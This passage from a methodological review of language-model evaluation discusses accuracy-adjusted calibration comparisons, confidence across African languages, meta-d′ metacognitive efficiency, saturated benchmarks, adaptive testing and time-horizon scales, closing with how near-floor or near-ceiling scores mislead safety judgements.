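Yang and colleagues compare models in three ways meant to remove the effect of accuracy. The strictest, which they call instance-aligned, uses only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. For the two Qwen models, that leaves 1,003 questions. Both models got about 600 of these right and 403 wrong, so each has an accuracy of 60% on them.

The distribution-aligned comparison keeps every answer but changes how much each one counts. If the stronger model has accuracy $a_1$ and the weaker one $a_2$, the stronger model's answers get the weights

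$$w_{\text{right}}=\frac{a_2}{a_1},\qquad w_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{1-a_2}{1-a_1}$$

Counting each right answer from Qwen2.5-72B as 0.58 of an answer and each wrong one as 2.07 answers lowers its weighted accuracy to 41.4%, the same as the small model's.

In the candidate-aligned comparison, each model rates its own answer and the other model's answer to every question, so both models rate the same answers. This can show when a model rates an answer highly because the answer is its own, but it tests more than whether a model can distinguish its own correct answers from its incorrect ones.

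| Comparison | ECE of the small model | ECE of the large model | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.328 | 0.206 | Large |
| Instance-aligned | 0.270 | 0.276 | Nearly equal |
| Distribution-aligned | 0.328 | 0.400 | Small |
| Candidate-aligned | 0.284 | 0.186 | Large |

The large model's advantage disappears in one comparison, reverses in another and remains in the third. Yang and colleagues repeated this for eight pairs of models on five datasets. Three pairs were a small and a large model from the same family, and the other five were the same model with more and less reasoning. They measured confidence in three ways: verbalised confidence, sample agreement, and the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true or false. With two scores (ECE and Brier) and three kinds of adjustment, they made 720 comparisons.

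The model with the better unadjusted score had the worse adjusted score in 265 of the 720 comparisons (37%). Many of these reversals were too small to be reliable. When Yang and colleagues drew new samples of the questions, 122 of the reversals persisted in at least 95% of the samples. They also applied a stricter test, which required the unadjusted and adjusted differences to have opposite signs and both to be clearly different from zero. At least one adjustment reversed the ranking by this test in 31 of 120 cases (26%) for ECE and 45 of 120 (38%) for the Brier score.

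Reversals were much less common when the two models' accuracies were within 10 points, but they did not become steadily more frequent as the gap grew beyond that. This is some evidence that the reversals come from accuracy and not just from noise, since noise would also reverse rankings between models of similar accuracy.

None of this helps much near a perfect score. To bring model C's 99% down to model B's 65%, each of C's two errors would have to count as 35 answers. The weighted result would be about as precise as one from 16 equally weighted answers. The instance-aligned comparison would keep between 128 and 132 questions, at most two of which both models got wrong, so we would learn almost nothing from it about how confident they are when wrong. In the study, reweighting usually reduced precision only slightly, but in the worst case the result was only as precise as one from 14% of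 the answers, equally weighted.

### What reweighting does to a calibrated model

Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, and another is right half the time and always states 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but neither model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. If an evaluator reweights the first model's answers to an accuracy of 50%, the model's stated confidence is still 90%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0 to 0.4. The second model's ECE stays at 0, so it now looks better calibrated.

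| Accuracy used for the comparison | ECE, model stating 90% | ECE, model stating 50% | Brier, model stating 90% | Brier, model stating 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's own | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 50% for both | 0.4 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 90% for both | 0 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Reweighting the second model up to 90% accuracy would have given the opposite ECE result. The Brier ranking also reverses at 50% but not at 90%. Yang and colleagues always match the stronger model's accuracy to the weaker one's and do not discuss how the choice of target affects the result.

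They don't answer this objection directly either. The nearest thing to a reply is an assumption in an appendix, which they call conditional exchangeability, that a model's confidence in its right answers, and its confidence in its wrong answers, would stay comparable if its accuracy changed. This is reasonable for a model that states 90% whatever the question, much like Claude Haiku 3 with its nearly constant confidence on LifeEval. It is wrong for a model that adjusts its confidence to the difficulty of the questions, stating 90% on an easy set and 50% on a harder one. The two kinds of model can give identical results on one test, so an evaluator would need a second, harder test to tell them apart.

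The distribution-aligned score is therefore best read as a stress test. It shows how badly calibrated a model would be if it made more errors without becoming less confident, which is useful to know for the heavily overconfident models in the study. It doesn't show that a model with a worse score is worse at judging its answers, and Yang and colleagues say that their main finding is not that larger or reasoning models are poorly calibrated.

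ECE would not measure error detection even if the models were fairly matched on accuracy. Grimbly's flat model has a far better ECE than an equally accurate model whose confidence separates every right answer from every wrong one.

### Matching difficulty

Reweighting doesn't change AUROC, because all right answers get one weight and all wrong answers get another. When two AUROCs differ, difficulty is the more likely confounder. Grimbly studied this by giving the same models the same questions in English and in 16 African languages. The accuracies are so different that this resembles a comparison between two models.

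The main test was AfriMMLU, which has 500 four-option questions per language, professionally translated from MMLU. The models answered each question four times, with each option appearing once in each position. Seven models averaged 69% accuracy in English and 35% in the African languages. The AUROC of their token probabilities was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages.

Grimbly tried several ways of making the English questions more comparable, all of which required a difficulty score for each question. One score was the question's error rate among up to 5,226 models from a public leaderboard, and the other came from the errors of the other models in the study.

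| English questions used | English lead in AUROC, leaderboard difficulty | English lead in AUROC, difficulty from the other models |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| Only the hardest, until English accuracy equals African accuracy | −0.015 | −0.024 |
| All, with hard questions counting more until accuracy is equal | 0.001 | 0.048 |
| Compared within ten levels of English difficulty | 0.191 | 0.157 |

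The gap nearly vanished when Grimbly matched accuracy, but between 54% and 91% of it remained when Grimbly compared questions of equal English difficulty. The percentage depended on the difficulty score and on how much weight each of the ten levels received.

The gap vanished in the accuracy-matched comparison because the models' confidence is also a poor guide to correctness on hard English questions. On the hardest tenth of English questions, ranked by leaderboard difficulty, the AUROC was only 0.54, lower than the African AUROC on all questions. The African calibration error (ECE) was 0.19 higher than the English ECE on the full set but 0.09 lower than the ECE on the hardest English questions, many of which the models answered wrongly with high confidence.

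As a control, Grimbly discarded right English answers at random until English accuracy fell to the African-language level. Across ten models, the AUROC gap was 0.219 before and 0.223 after. So a smaller share of right answers doesn't lower AUROC by itself, and the change in the accuracy-matched comparison must come from which questions it keeps.

The control does not rule out lucky guesses as an explanation, though. Discarding right answers at random removes known answers and lucky guesses in the same proportion, so lucky guesses still make up a much smaller share of the right answers in the English results than in the African ones. Under the know-or-guess model, perfect self-knowledge would give an AUROC of about 0.93 at the English accuracy and 0.70 at the African accuracy. These limits differ by 0.23, slightly more than the gap Grimbly measured. Real models don't always either know an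 answer or guess at random, but luck could plausibly explain a large part of the raw gap.

### Why the two adjustments disagree

If translation made every question harder for the model but left its ability to judge its own answers unchanged, an accuracy-matched comparison would find little or no gap, since the model's confidence in English would be just as poor on equally hard questions. A comparison that matched questions by their difficulty in English would still find a large gap, because it would pair easy English questions with translations that are hard for the model. Both results would be correct, because the two comparisons measure different things.

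On AfriMMLU, the model's confidence is roughly no worse in African languages than on English questions that it gets wrong equally often. But accuracy in that comparison is only about 35% on a four-option test, where lucky guesses leave little room for AUROCs to differ. The comparison also matches hard English questions with African-language questions of all difficulties, and that wider range can raise the African-language AUROC because confidence can separate easy questions from hard ones. When Grimbly used the same hard questions in both languages, the English AUROC was still slightly higher, by 0.046 or 0.062 depending on the difficulty score.

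Comparing questions of equal English difficulty shows how confidence changes when the language changes but the kind of question stays the same. Neither language's AUROC is raised by distinguishing easy questions from hard ones across the whole test. Confidence was worse in the African languages, but so was accuracy. On the easiest 40% of questions, by leaderboard difficulty, accuracy was 46 to 56 points lower in the African languages than in English. On the hardest 10%, it was one point lower. The difference in AUROC closely followed the difference in accuracy (correlation 0.86), and the fitted AUROC difference was close to zero where the accuracies were equal.

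Grimbly concludes that the remaining gap could come from weaker confidence or from questions that are harder in the African languages, and recommends reporting both the raw gap and one adjusted for difficulty. Reporting both is sensible, but the adjusted figure depends on a good measure of difficulty. English and African accuracy correlated at only 0.35 across AfriMMLU questions, so a question's difficulty in English is a fairly poor predictor of how hard its translations are. The result also varied by task. On AfriXNLI, where models decide whether one sentence follows from another, matching accuracy reversed the gap, giving the African languages a lead of up to 0.10.

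These comparisons also need scores that are neither near chance nor near perfect. Grimbly left out three models designed or adapted for African languages because they scored at or below chance even in English, which made their confidence impossible to assess. The gap in AUROC was even larger on Uhura ARC-Easy, a science test, but the models made too few errors in English for Grimbly to match accuracy or difficulty.

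### What the gap costs a user

A user who relies on the model in Swahili or Yoruba may not care whether poor results come from difficulty or weak confidence. Grimbly therefore measured what share of African-language questions a model could answer, starting with the ones it was most confident about, without exceeding its error rate in English. The average was 7.6%, with a 95% interval from 5.1% to 10.4%. Swahili had the highest share, at about 20%, and most of the languages were below 10%.

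With a perfect ranking of the same answers, the figure would have been 50.8%. A perfectly ranked model would give all its right answers first and then add wrong ones until it reached the English error rate. If its accuracies are $a_{\text{Afr}}$ and $a_{\text{Eng}}$, it could answer a share of

$$\frac{a_{\text{Afr}}}{a_{\text{Eng}}}$$

which is about a half when African accuracy is half of English accuracy. Low accuracy therefore accounts for 49 points of the shortfall from 100%, and imperfect ranking for the other 43.

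This measure is easier to interpret than either adjusted AUROC because it isn't meant to separate confidence from difficulty. It is somewhat optimistic, since Grimbly chose each threshold using the same answers that determined the result. It also depends on the few most confident answers, so a small change in their order could alter the result a lot.

### Dividing by task performance

Psychologists faced the same problem with people. People who find a task easy usually spot their own mistakes more easily, so a fair measure of self-knowledge must account for how well they did the task. The usual solution comes from signal detection theory, which describes how an observer makes a choice from noisy evidence.

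Suppose a model has to decide whether sentences are positive or negative. The theory treats its evidence about each sentence as a number that tends to be higher for positive sentences. The numbers for positive and negative sentences form two bell curves of equal width, and the model answers "positive" when the number is above a cut-off. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"):

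$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of positive sentences that the model labels positive, $F$ is the share of negative sentences that it labels positive, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. If $H$ is 84% and $F$ is 16%, $d'$ is about 2. A model that can't distinguish the two kinds of sentence has a $d'$ of 0.

An ideal observer would base its confidence on how far the evidence lies from the cut-off. Even this confidence would be imperfect, because evidence sometimes points strongly to the wrong answer. The table gives the AUROC of this confidence when the cut-off is halfway between the two curves.

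| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC of an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

An AUROC of 0.80 is therefore the best possible result for an observer who is right 84% of the time, but a mediocre one for an observer who is right 93% of the time. Meta-d′ expresses this on the same scale as d′. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that the evaluator observed. Dividing it by the real d′ gives a ratio, often called metacognitive efficiency:

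$$M=\frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

If a model has a d′ of 2, but its confidence is only as good as that of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1, then the ratio $M$ is 0.5. An $M$ of 1 means the model's confidence uses all the information behind its choice.

The result depends on the theory's assumptions about how errors arise. At 69% accuracy on a two-option task, the ideal observer has an AUROC of 0.66, but a model that had learned some answers, guessed the rest at random and gave lower confidence to every guess would score 0.78. A real model with an AUROC of 0.66 could therefore look perfect or unimpressive, depending on which assumptions are used.

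### What studies of language models have found

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied the method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The theory requires tasks with two possible answers, so the models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted the word "the" from it. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

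The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so all three models' confidence was quite informative, but less so than an ideal observer's. AUROC largely followed d′, with a rank correlation of 0.9 over the nine combinations of model and task. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed significantly between tasks but the ratio did not, which suggests that the differences in AUROC came from the tasks rather than from how well the models assessed their own answers.

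In one case, DeepSeek had a higher AUROC on positive and negative sentences than Mistral had on speech and writing, but Mistral had the higher ratio. But when Servajean and Servajean compared different models on the same task, AUROC and the ratio mostly agreed. Correcting for d′ seems to matter most when d′ varies a lot, as it did between their tasks.

The ratio also depends on how the evaluator asks for confidence. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence on several numerical scales. On the usual 0–100 scale, the ratios ran from 0.62 to 0.92, and the three most common numbers made up at least 78% of each model's ratings. Llama-4-Maverick's ratio was 0.82 on the 0–100 scale, 0.89 on a 0–20 scale and 0.63 on a 60–100 scale. GPT-5.2's ratio fell from 0.92 on the 0–100 scale to 0.69 on the 60–100 scale, below most of the other models' ratios on the 0–100 scale.

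A deeper problem with Dai and Wang's numbers is that neither part of the ratio measures how well the model did the task. Calculating d′ requires two fixed answers, which their mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions don't have. They instead calculated d′ from how often right and wrong answers received high confidence, so both parts of the ratio come from the same comparison of confidence with correctness.

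An earlier version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) used a similar approach, which Cacioli later abandoned. When both halves of the ratio come from the same table, the ratio should be near 1 by construction, and any departure reflects the shape of the confidence distributions. In Cacioli's data, the ratio and a measure of that shape ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.95. Dai and Wang's results are still good evidence that the scale affects confidence scores, but their ratios don't show how efficiently the models judge themselves.

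### An alternative for open-ended questions

For questions without two fixed answers, Cacioli uses a measure from information theory. It is the share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that the model's confidence removes:

$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

The denominator is the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct when only the model's accuracy is known, and the numerator is how much that uncertainty falls when the confidence is also known. The measure is 0 if confidence gives no information about correctness and 1 if correctness can be predicted with certainty from confidence. It does not assume normal distributions.

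Four small models answered 5,000 trivia questions. Their confidence, taken from token probabilities, removed between 15% and 30% of the uncertainty about whether their answers were correct. Ranking the models by this percentage gave the same order as ranking them by AUROC, a simpler score, both on these questions and on a second set.

The study also shows that errors by a marking program can create a relationship between models' accuracy and how informative their confidence is. Cacioli first reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence was, without exception among the four models. But the program had rejected many right answers because they appeared inside longer sentences. It rejected 53% of the answers that human judges accepted from one model, and 26% from another. After Cacioli corrected the marks, Mistral-7B fell from first to third in how informative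 its confidence was. The correlation with accuracy changed from −1.00 to −0.80 on the trivia questions and to zero on the second set. With only four models, even a correlation of −0.80 is weak evidence of a relationship.

### Why the ratio breaks down at both ends

The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is unreliable when d′ is close to zero. Suppose a two-answer test has 100 questions for each answer, and a model gets 52% of each kind right. Its d′ is 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.18, so the true value could plausibly lie between −0.25 and 0.45. If its meta-d′ is 0.2, the ratio is 2, which would mean its confidence contains twice as much information as its answers. If d′ were 0.45 instead, the same meta-d′ would give a ratio of about 0.4. The ratio grows without limit as d′ falls toward zero, and turns negative when d′ is below zero.

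*Metacognition in LLMs*, a review by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), also lists a version that subtracts d′ from meta-d′ instead of dividing by it. This avoids the extreme values that come from dividing by a d′ close to zero when accuracy is near chance, although d′ and meta-d′ are both still uncertain there. It doesn't help near a perfect score, where d′ becomes unstable.

Suppose a model makes two errors on the same 200 questions. If it makes one on each kind of question, its d′ is 4.65. If it makes both on the same kind, either $H$ is 100% or $F$ is 0%, and d′ is infinite. A common correction is to add half an answer to each count, which gives a d′ of 4.35 in the first case and 4.54 in the second. But the correction also gives a finite d′ to a model with no errors, and that value depends on the length of the test, at 5.2 with 200 questions and 6.6 with 2,000.

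Model C's meta-d′, like its AUROC, depends on the confidence ratings of its two errors. Servajean and Servajean avoided this problem by using very large tests. After trying the method on simulated data, they used 20,000 sentences for each model on the task with positive and negative sentences, where the models' d′ was above 3, and 10,000 for the other tasks. With a d′ of 3 and a cut-off halfway between the curves, 20,000 sentences produce about 1,300 errors, and 200 would produce about 13.

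Even with enough data, the meta-d′ ratio may not completely remove the effect of task performance. Servajean and Servajean note that recent work has challenged the long-held view that the ratio is independent of d′ and of a general tendency towards high or low confidence. They also describe Dobromir Rahnev's alternative, which divides the observed AUROC by the AUROC that signal detection theory predicts. After comparing several such measures, Rahnev still considered the meta-d′ ratio a good default.

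Cacioli's information measure has a similar weakness near a perfect score. It divides by the uncertainty about whether answers are correct, which is very small at 99% accuracy, so small chance variations in the numerator have a large effect. If an evaluator sorts model C's 200 answers into eight equal groups by confidence, and that confidence is unrelated to correctness, the two errors will still fall into one or two of the groups. On average, the confidence will appear to remove 27% of the uncertainty, compared with about 3% for model B. Cacioli corrects for this by shuffling the confidence values many times and subtracting the average result. This removes the bias, but model C's result still depends on only two errors.

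## Excluding, repairing or replacing uninformative tests

An evaluator can leave out, repair or replace a test that gives little information about some of the models. Leaving it out takes the least work, but it can change the ranking of the models or even the question that the study answers.

### Leaving out a whole test

In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested 41 small models on working out what a user wants from a short request, such as a request to set an alarm. They call a benchmark saturated if more than half of the models score above 80%. Of their nine benchmarks, only SNIPS was saturated, with 32 models above 80%. They recommend giving SNIPS less emphasis because it no longer separates current models.

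The paper's own results show that SNIPS does distinguish between models. Scores ranged from 0.2% to 99.8%, the widest range of the nine benchmarks. Even among the 32 high scorers, BLOOM-7B (91.4%) and the best model (99.8%) were 42 questions apart on a 500-question test, a gap of more than six standard errors. The rule is based only on how many models score above a fixed line, so it doesn't take the differences between them into account.

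SNIPS has only seven possible answers, which is a better reason to rely on it less. BLOOM-7B scored 25% on MASSIVE, a similar test with 60 possible answers, so a high score on SNIPS is weak evidence that a model will do well on harder versions of the task.

The rule can also overrate a test. No model scored above 80% on MASSIVE, and Ganesh and colleagues label it highly discriminating. But the five best models scored between 68.6% and 71.8%, with no statistically significant differences between them. (The highest p-value in the paper, 0.34, looks too low for two models that are one question apart, but a higher value would be even weaker evidence of a difference.) Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index, with its default exponent, would be 0.95 for MASSIVE. MASSIVE therefore helps little in choosing among the five best models, while SNIPS could still rule out some of the worst.

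Leaving out a test is easiest to defend when the reason has nothing to do with the scores. Ganesh and colleagues excluded the ATIS benchmark from their overall ranking because its prompt, unlike the others, contained worked examples. This decision was sound, but it still swapped the second- and third-placed models. They kept SNIPS in the ranking but averaged it with two other benchmarks and counted the three as one of six groups, so it made up only an eighteenth of the total.

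### Leaving out questions by their results

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate economics problems, with and without a red herring, an irrelevant passage added to the problem. Each model answered each version ten times and was asked for an explanation in five of them. The red herring lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

In about a fifth of the model–problem pairs, the model never solved the problem without a red herring, so adding one could not lower its score. Akimitsu reports the effect with and without these pairs, in both cases using only pairs for which the model had also rated the problem's difficulty.

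| Pairs included | Number of pairs | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2,157 | −12.6 |
| Solved at least once without the red herring | 1,718 | −17.1 |
| Solved at least 20% of the time | 1,616 | −18.5 |
| Solved at least half the time | 1,394 | −21.4 |

Akimitsu keeps the full sample as the main result, because failing a hard problem every time is an ordinary outcome. The other rows measure only how much the red herring hurts on problems the model can otherwise solve. Someone deploying a model on problems of every difficulty needs the full-sample figure, while someone studying how distraction works may prefer one of the others.

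The lower rows are also biased, because the same answers determine which pairs are kept and serve as the baseline for the effect. If the never-solved pairs had contributed zero, removing them would have raised the effect to 15.8 points. It rose to 17.1, so the models must have solved roughly 5% of those problems when the red herring was present. It is more likely that the models had failed all ten earlier attempts by chance than that an irrelevant passage helped them.

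This bias would lower model B's score even without a red herring. Suppose an evaluator keeps only the 130 questions that B got right and asks them again with the options shuffled. Under the know-or-guess model, B knew roughly 107 of the answers and guessed the other 23. It would get the 107 right again but only about six of the 23, so its accuracy on these questions would fall from 100% to 87% even though B had not changed.

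An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the questions with one set of answers and measuring the effect with another. In Akimitsu's experiment, for example, an evaluator could use two of the five runs to choose which pairs to keep and the other three to measure the effect. An evaluator could also choose the pairs using a pilot study or the results of other models.

The evaluator should also fix the cut-off before seeing any results. Otherwise, they could report any effect in the table, from 13 to 21 points, and justify the choice afterwards. Ganesh and colleagues left models that scored 30% or less on MASSIVE out of their discussion of typing errors, reasoning that near-random models give noisy results. But 30% is far above chance, since random guessing among 60 answers would score under 2%.

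### Repairing a test

The most direct repair for model C is to ask it more questions. C would need to make 45 errors for its AUROC to be about as precise as B's, which would take 4,500 questions at its observed error rate. But C's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12% to 3.6%, so it might need as few as 1,250 questions or more than 37,000. Instead of fixing the number of questions in advance, the evaluator could keep testing until C has made 45 errors. After $k$ errors in $N$ questions, the unbiased estimate of the error rate is then $\frac{k-1}{N-1}$, because stopping on an error makes $k/N$ slightly too high on average.

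Repeating the same questions is cheaper than writing new ones. Let $V_b$ be the variance in the model's chance of success from question to question, and $V_w$ the average variance between repeated answers to the same question. With $n$ questions and $r$ runs, the standard error of accuracy is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{V_b+V_w/r}{n}}$$

More runs reduce only the second part. The table shows this for A and B under the know-or-guess model, assuming they guess afresh on each run.

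| Model | 200 questions, one run | 200 questions, five runs | 1,000 questions, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1 points | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| B | 3.4 points | 2.8 points | 1.5 points |

Repeating questions works almost as well for A as adding new ones, because nearly all the variation in its answers is luck. Repetition helps much less for B, and even less if a model tends to repeat its guesses. For C, it would mainly show whether the same two errors happen again.

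Akimitsu's experiment shows the limits of repeating the same problems. Its 45,402 scored answers came from only 60 problems and 38 models. Averaging each set of five repeated answers before the analysis left the standard error of the main effect unchanged at 2.7 points, because the analysis already treated answers to the same problem, and answers from the same model, as related.

Sometimes the answer key needs repair. For 21 of the 41 models, the most common error on MASSIVE was to label a request to play music as a question about music. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that the two labels overlap, and propose either defining them in the prompt or reporting a second score with them merged. Merging only requires marking the old answers again, but it would hide any real failure to tell a command from a question.

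If the evaluator can't repair the test, the best option is to report the counts and mark the measure as not estimable. The calibration table from Ganesh and colleagues shows how reporting a score can be more misleading than leaving it out. Pythia-1.4B, which got 3% of the requests right and had low confidence throughout, has the lowest ECE of all 41 models, 0.032. Its Brier score was 0.035, slightly worse than the 0.029 it would have got by always stating 3% confidence. Ganesh and colleagues warn readers that the best-calibrated model need not be the best model.

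Blanks can also make averages misleading. If an evaluator omits every condition with too few errors, the average AUROC covers only the conditions where the model made more errors.

### Removing the easy questions

Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, shorten existing benchmarks by removing questions that add little to a ranking. They count a question as easy if seven leading open models all answer it correctly with confidence above 0.8. They remove a random 90% of these questions and keep the rest in case a later model fails them. They also remove questions that all seven models can answer confidently from the options alone, and half of each group of very similar questions.

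| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Best model's score before | Best model's score after | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 3,530 | 1,097 | 93.9% | 83.0% | 0.95 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 8,000 | 84.1% | 74.3% | 0.98 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 802 | 88.5% | 84.5% | 0.97 |

The rank correlation compares the order of 29 models before and after filtering, and 1 means an identical order. An evaluator who only wants to rank models can therefore use less than a third of ARC and get almost the same ranking. Filtering also raised ARC's correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences, from 0.78 to 0.85. It barely changed this correlation for the other two benchmarks.

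Removing questions that every strong model passes lowers all their scores without adding any information. The lower scores therefore don't show that these benchmarks are not yet saturated, although Gupta and colleagues take them as a sign of this. On ARC, filtering reduced the best model's errors from about 215 to 186. Its lead over the second model grew from 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points but shrank from about 18 questions to 12.

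Filtering can also concentrate label errors, as it seems to have done in benchmarks built from parts of ImageNet. Gupta and colleagues tried to remove wrong answer keys automatically and were not satisfied with the results.

The filter also changes the mix of subjects. It removed 73% of MMLU's questions on high-school government and politics but only 4% of those on abstract algebra. It also slightly favours models other than the seven used to identify the easy questions, because those seven lose only right answers, while another model may lose some wrong ones. The effect on these rankings was evidently small, but filtering with models that aren't being ranked would avoid it.

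### Choosing questions for each model

A fixed set of questions suits some models better than others. Adaptive testing instead uses a model's answers so far to choose each new question to give the most information about that model. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* tried this on six models at many points in their training, using the results of 102 other models to estimate the questions' properties.

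A good test should show steady improvement as training continues. With 500 HellaSwag questions, one model's accuracy on randomly chosen questions had a correlation of 0.91 with training progress, while its ability estimated from adaptively chosen questions had a correlation of 0.99. Late in training, the accuracy had levelled off while the estimated ability was still rising. Adaptive testing results also correlated more strongly with training progress than results from Gupta and colleagues' filtered version of ARC Challenge with the same number of questions (0.97 against 0.88).

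Adaptive question selection also avoided most label errors, because faulty questions often have low discrimination. Random sets of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 for adaptive sets.

Adaptive testing can only select from existing questions. Every question that all 102 models failed received the same maximum difficulty, so the method can't identify which of them would best suit a stronger model. Measuring a model that answers nearly all the hardest questions correctly still requires a new test.

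*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) uses adaptive testing to rank models on tasks such as summarising and translating, where answers receive graded scores. The program keeps testing models that are next to each other in the ranking until it can order them with 95% confidence, and reports a tie if the budget runs out first. To rank four models, it used an average of 87 answers in total, or 2% of a full evaluation. Its rankings had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the full results, compared with 0.62 for random questions and 0.71 for a fixed set of informative ones.

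Allowing ties is particularly useful near a ceiling, where a forced order would be mostly luck. The program was conservative, labelling 51% of pairs as ties when the full data showed only 26%. The orders it did give were right 99% of the time. But the 95% confidence applies to each pair separately, so with five closely matched models the chance of at least one wrong order could be nearly one in five. Balkır and colleagues left out one measure because the models' scores were almost identical, although it would have been a good test of whether the program reports ties correctly.

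A fixed set of questions can fail without warning on new model families. Balkır and colleagues chose questions using OpenAI, Llama and Gemini models, then ranked three models from other families. The fixed set ranked them correctly on five of nine measures, but its rankings on both TruthfulQA measures correlated negatively with the correct order (−0.27 and −0.33). Adaptive testing achieved correlations of 0.57 and 0.87 on those two measures.

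Someone first has to run many models on the full test to estimate each question's difficulty. Balkır and colleagues calculate that this step saves more work than it takes only after about 70 further model evaluations, so a team comparing three models once is better off running the whole test.

### Joining easy and hard tests

An evaluator can also add a harder test and put both tests on one scale by linking them through models with informative scores on both. Suppose model A scores 40% and model B 90% on an easy open-ended test, while B scores 10% and model C 60% on a hard one. In log-odds, B is 2.6 units above A on the first test, and C is 2.6 units above B on the second. C is therefore 5.2 units above A, although neither test measured both well. This assumes that the tests measure the same ability and that their questions have equal discrimination.

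The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale to compare models across a wide range of ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, places short and long tasks on one scale by the time skilled people need to complete them. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% success rate.

Such a scale still needs new tasks at the top. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original time horizons took people eight hours or less. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), has a longer full title, which adds that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult. The update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's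 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The update also includes tasks that test judgement. Newsroom America describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. This score is at the floor, so it doesn't show how close the models came to designing a useful one.

Equal steps on a joined scale may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks taking 30. Lengthening the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models whose ability rose steadily would appear to improve faster while their horizons were in the easier range.

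The human times are also uncertain, which makes any single time horizon less reliable than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for this uncertainty changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error as large as the differences between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

A joined scale also depends on the tasks in it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

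### Safety decisions

A near-zero score on a test of dangerous capabilities is reassuring only if the evaluator gave the model a fair chance to succeed. In the study by Ganesh and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 0% on MASSIVE because the evaluators allowed only 20 tokens of output, which the model used up on reasoning before it reached an answer. With five worked examples in the prompt, the same model scored 85.8% on ATIS, although always giving the most common answer would have scored 74.6%. If MASSIVE had been a test of dangerous capabilities, a developer could have mistaken the 0% score for evidence of safety.

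A safety score that counts wrong answers as safe can also hide chance-level performance. Spagliardi and colleagues score WMDP-Bio, a four-option test of dangerous biological knowledge, this way. A model that knew nothing and guessed every answer would get a safety score of only about 75%. Scores well below 95% therefore don't show that the test has room to measure safer models, though Spagliardi and colleagues take the absence of scores above 95% as a sign that it is less prone to saturation.

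A near-perfect score on a test of dangerous knowledge can't support a claim that the model lacks that knowledge. It also doesn't prove that the model could help someone carry out an attack, because that takes more than answering questions. Until harder practical tests settle whether it could, the cautious choice is to apply the safeguards that the capability would require.

Near-perfect scores on harmlessness tests leave rare failures poorly measured. The best model on Anthropic Red Team gave one unsafe reply to 1,000 hostile prompts. By the exact method, its true rate on similar prompts could be anywhere from 0.0025% to 0.56%. Retesting with the same prompts or changing the scale would not narrow that range much.

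Shortened safety tests make this worse if evaluators use them for more than ranking. Spagliardi and colleagues used adaptive selection to choose prompts from AIR-Bench 2024, and needed only six of its 5,694 to rank models with a correlation of 0.91. But a model that replied safely to six randomly chosen prompts could still fail up to 39% of the time. Adaptive selection also didn't always rank models better than random selection. The two did equally well on HarmBench, and with 3,000 SafetyBench questions, random selection reached a correlation of 0.97 while adaptive selection reached only 0.82.

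Some safety rules now depend on the rate of progress instead of a single test score. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes one such rule in the policy Anthropic adopted in July 2026. The rule applies when capabilities improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already reached this threshold.

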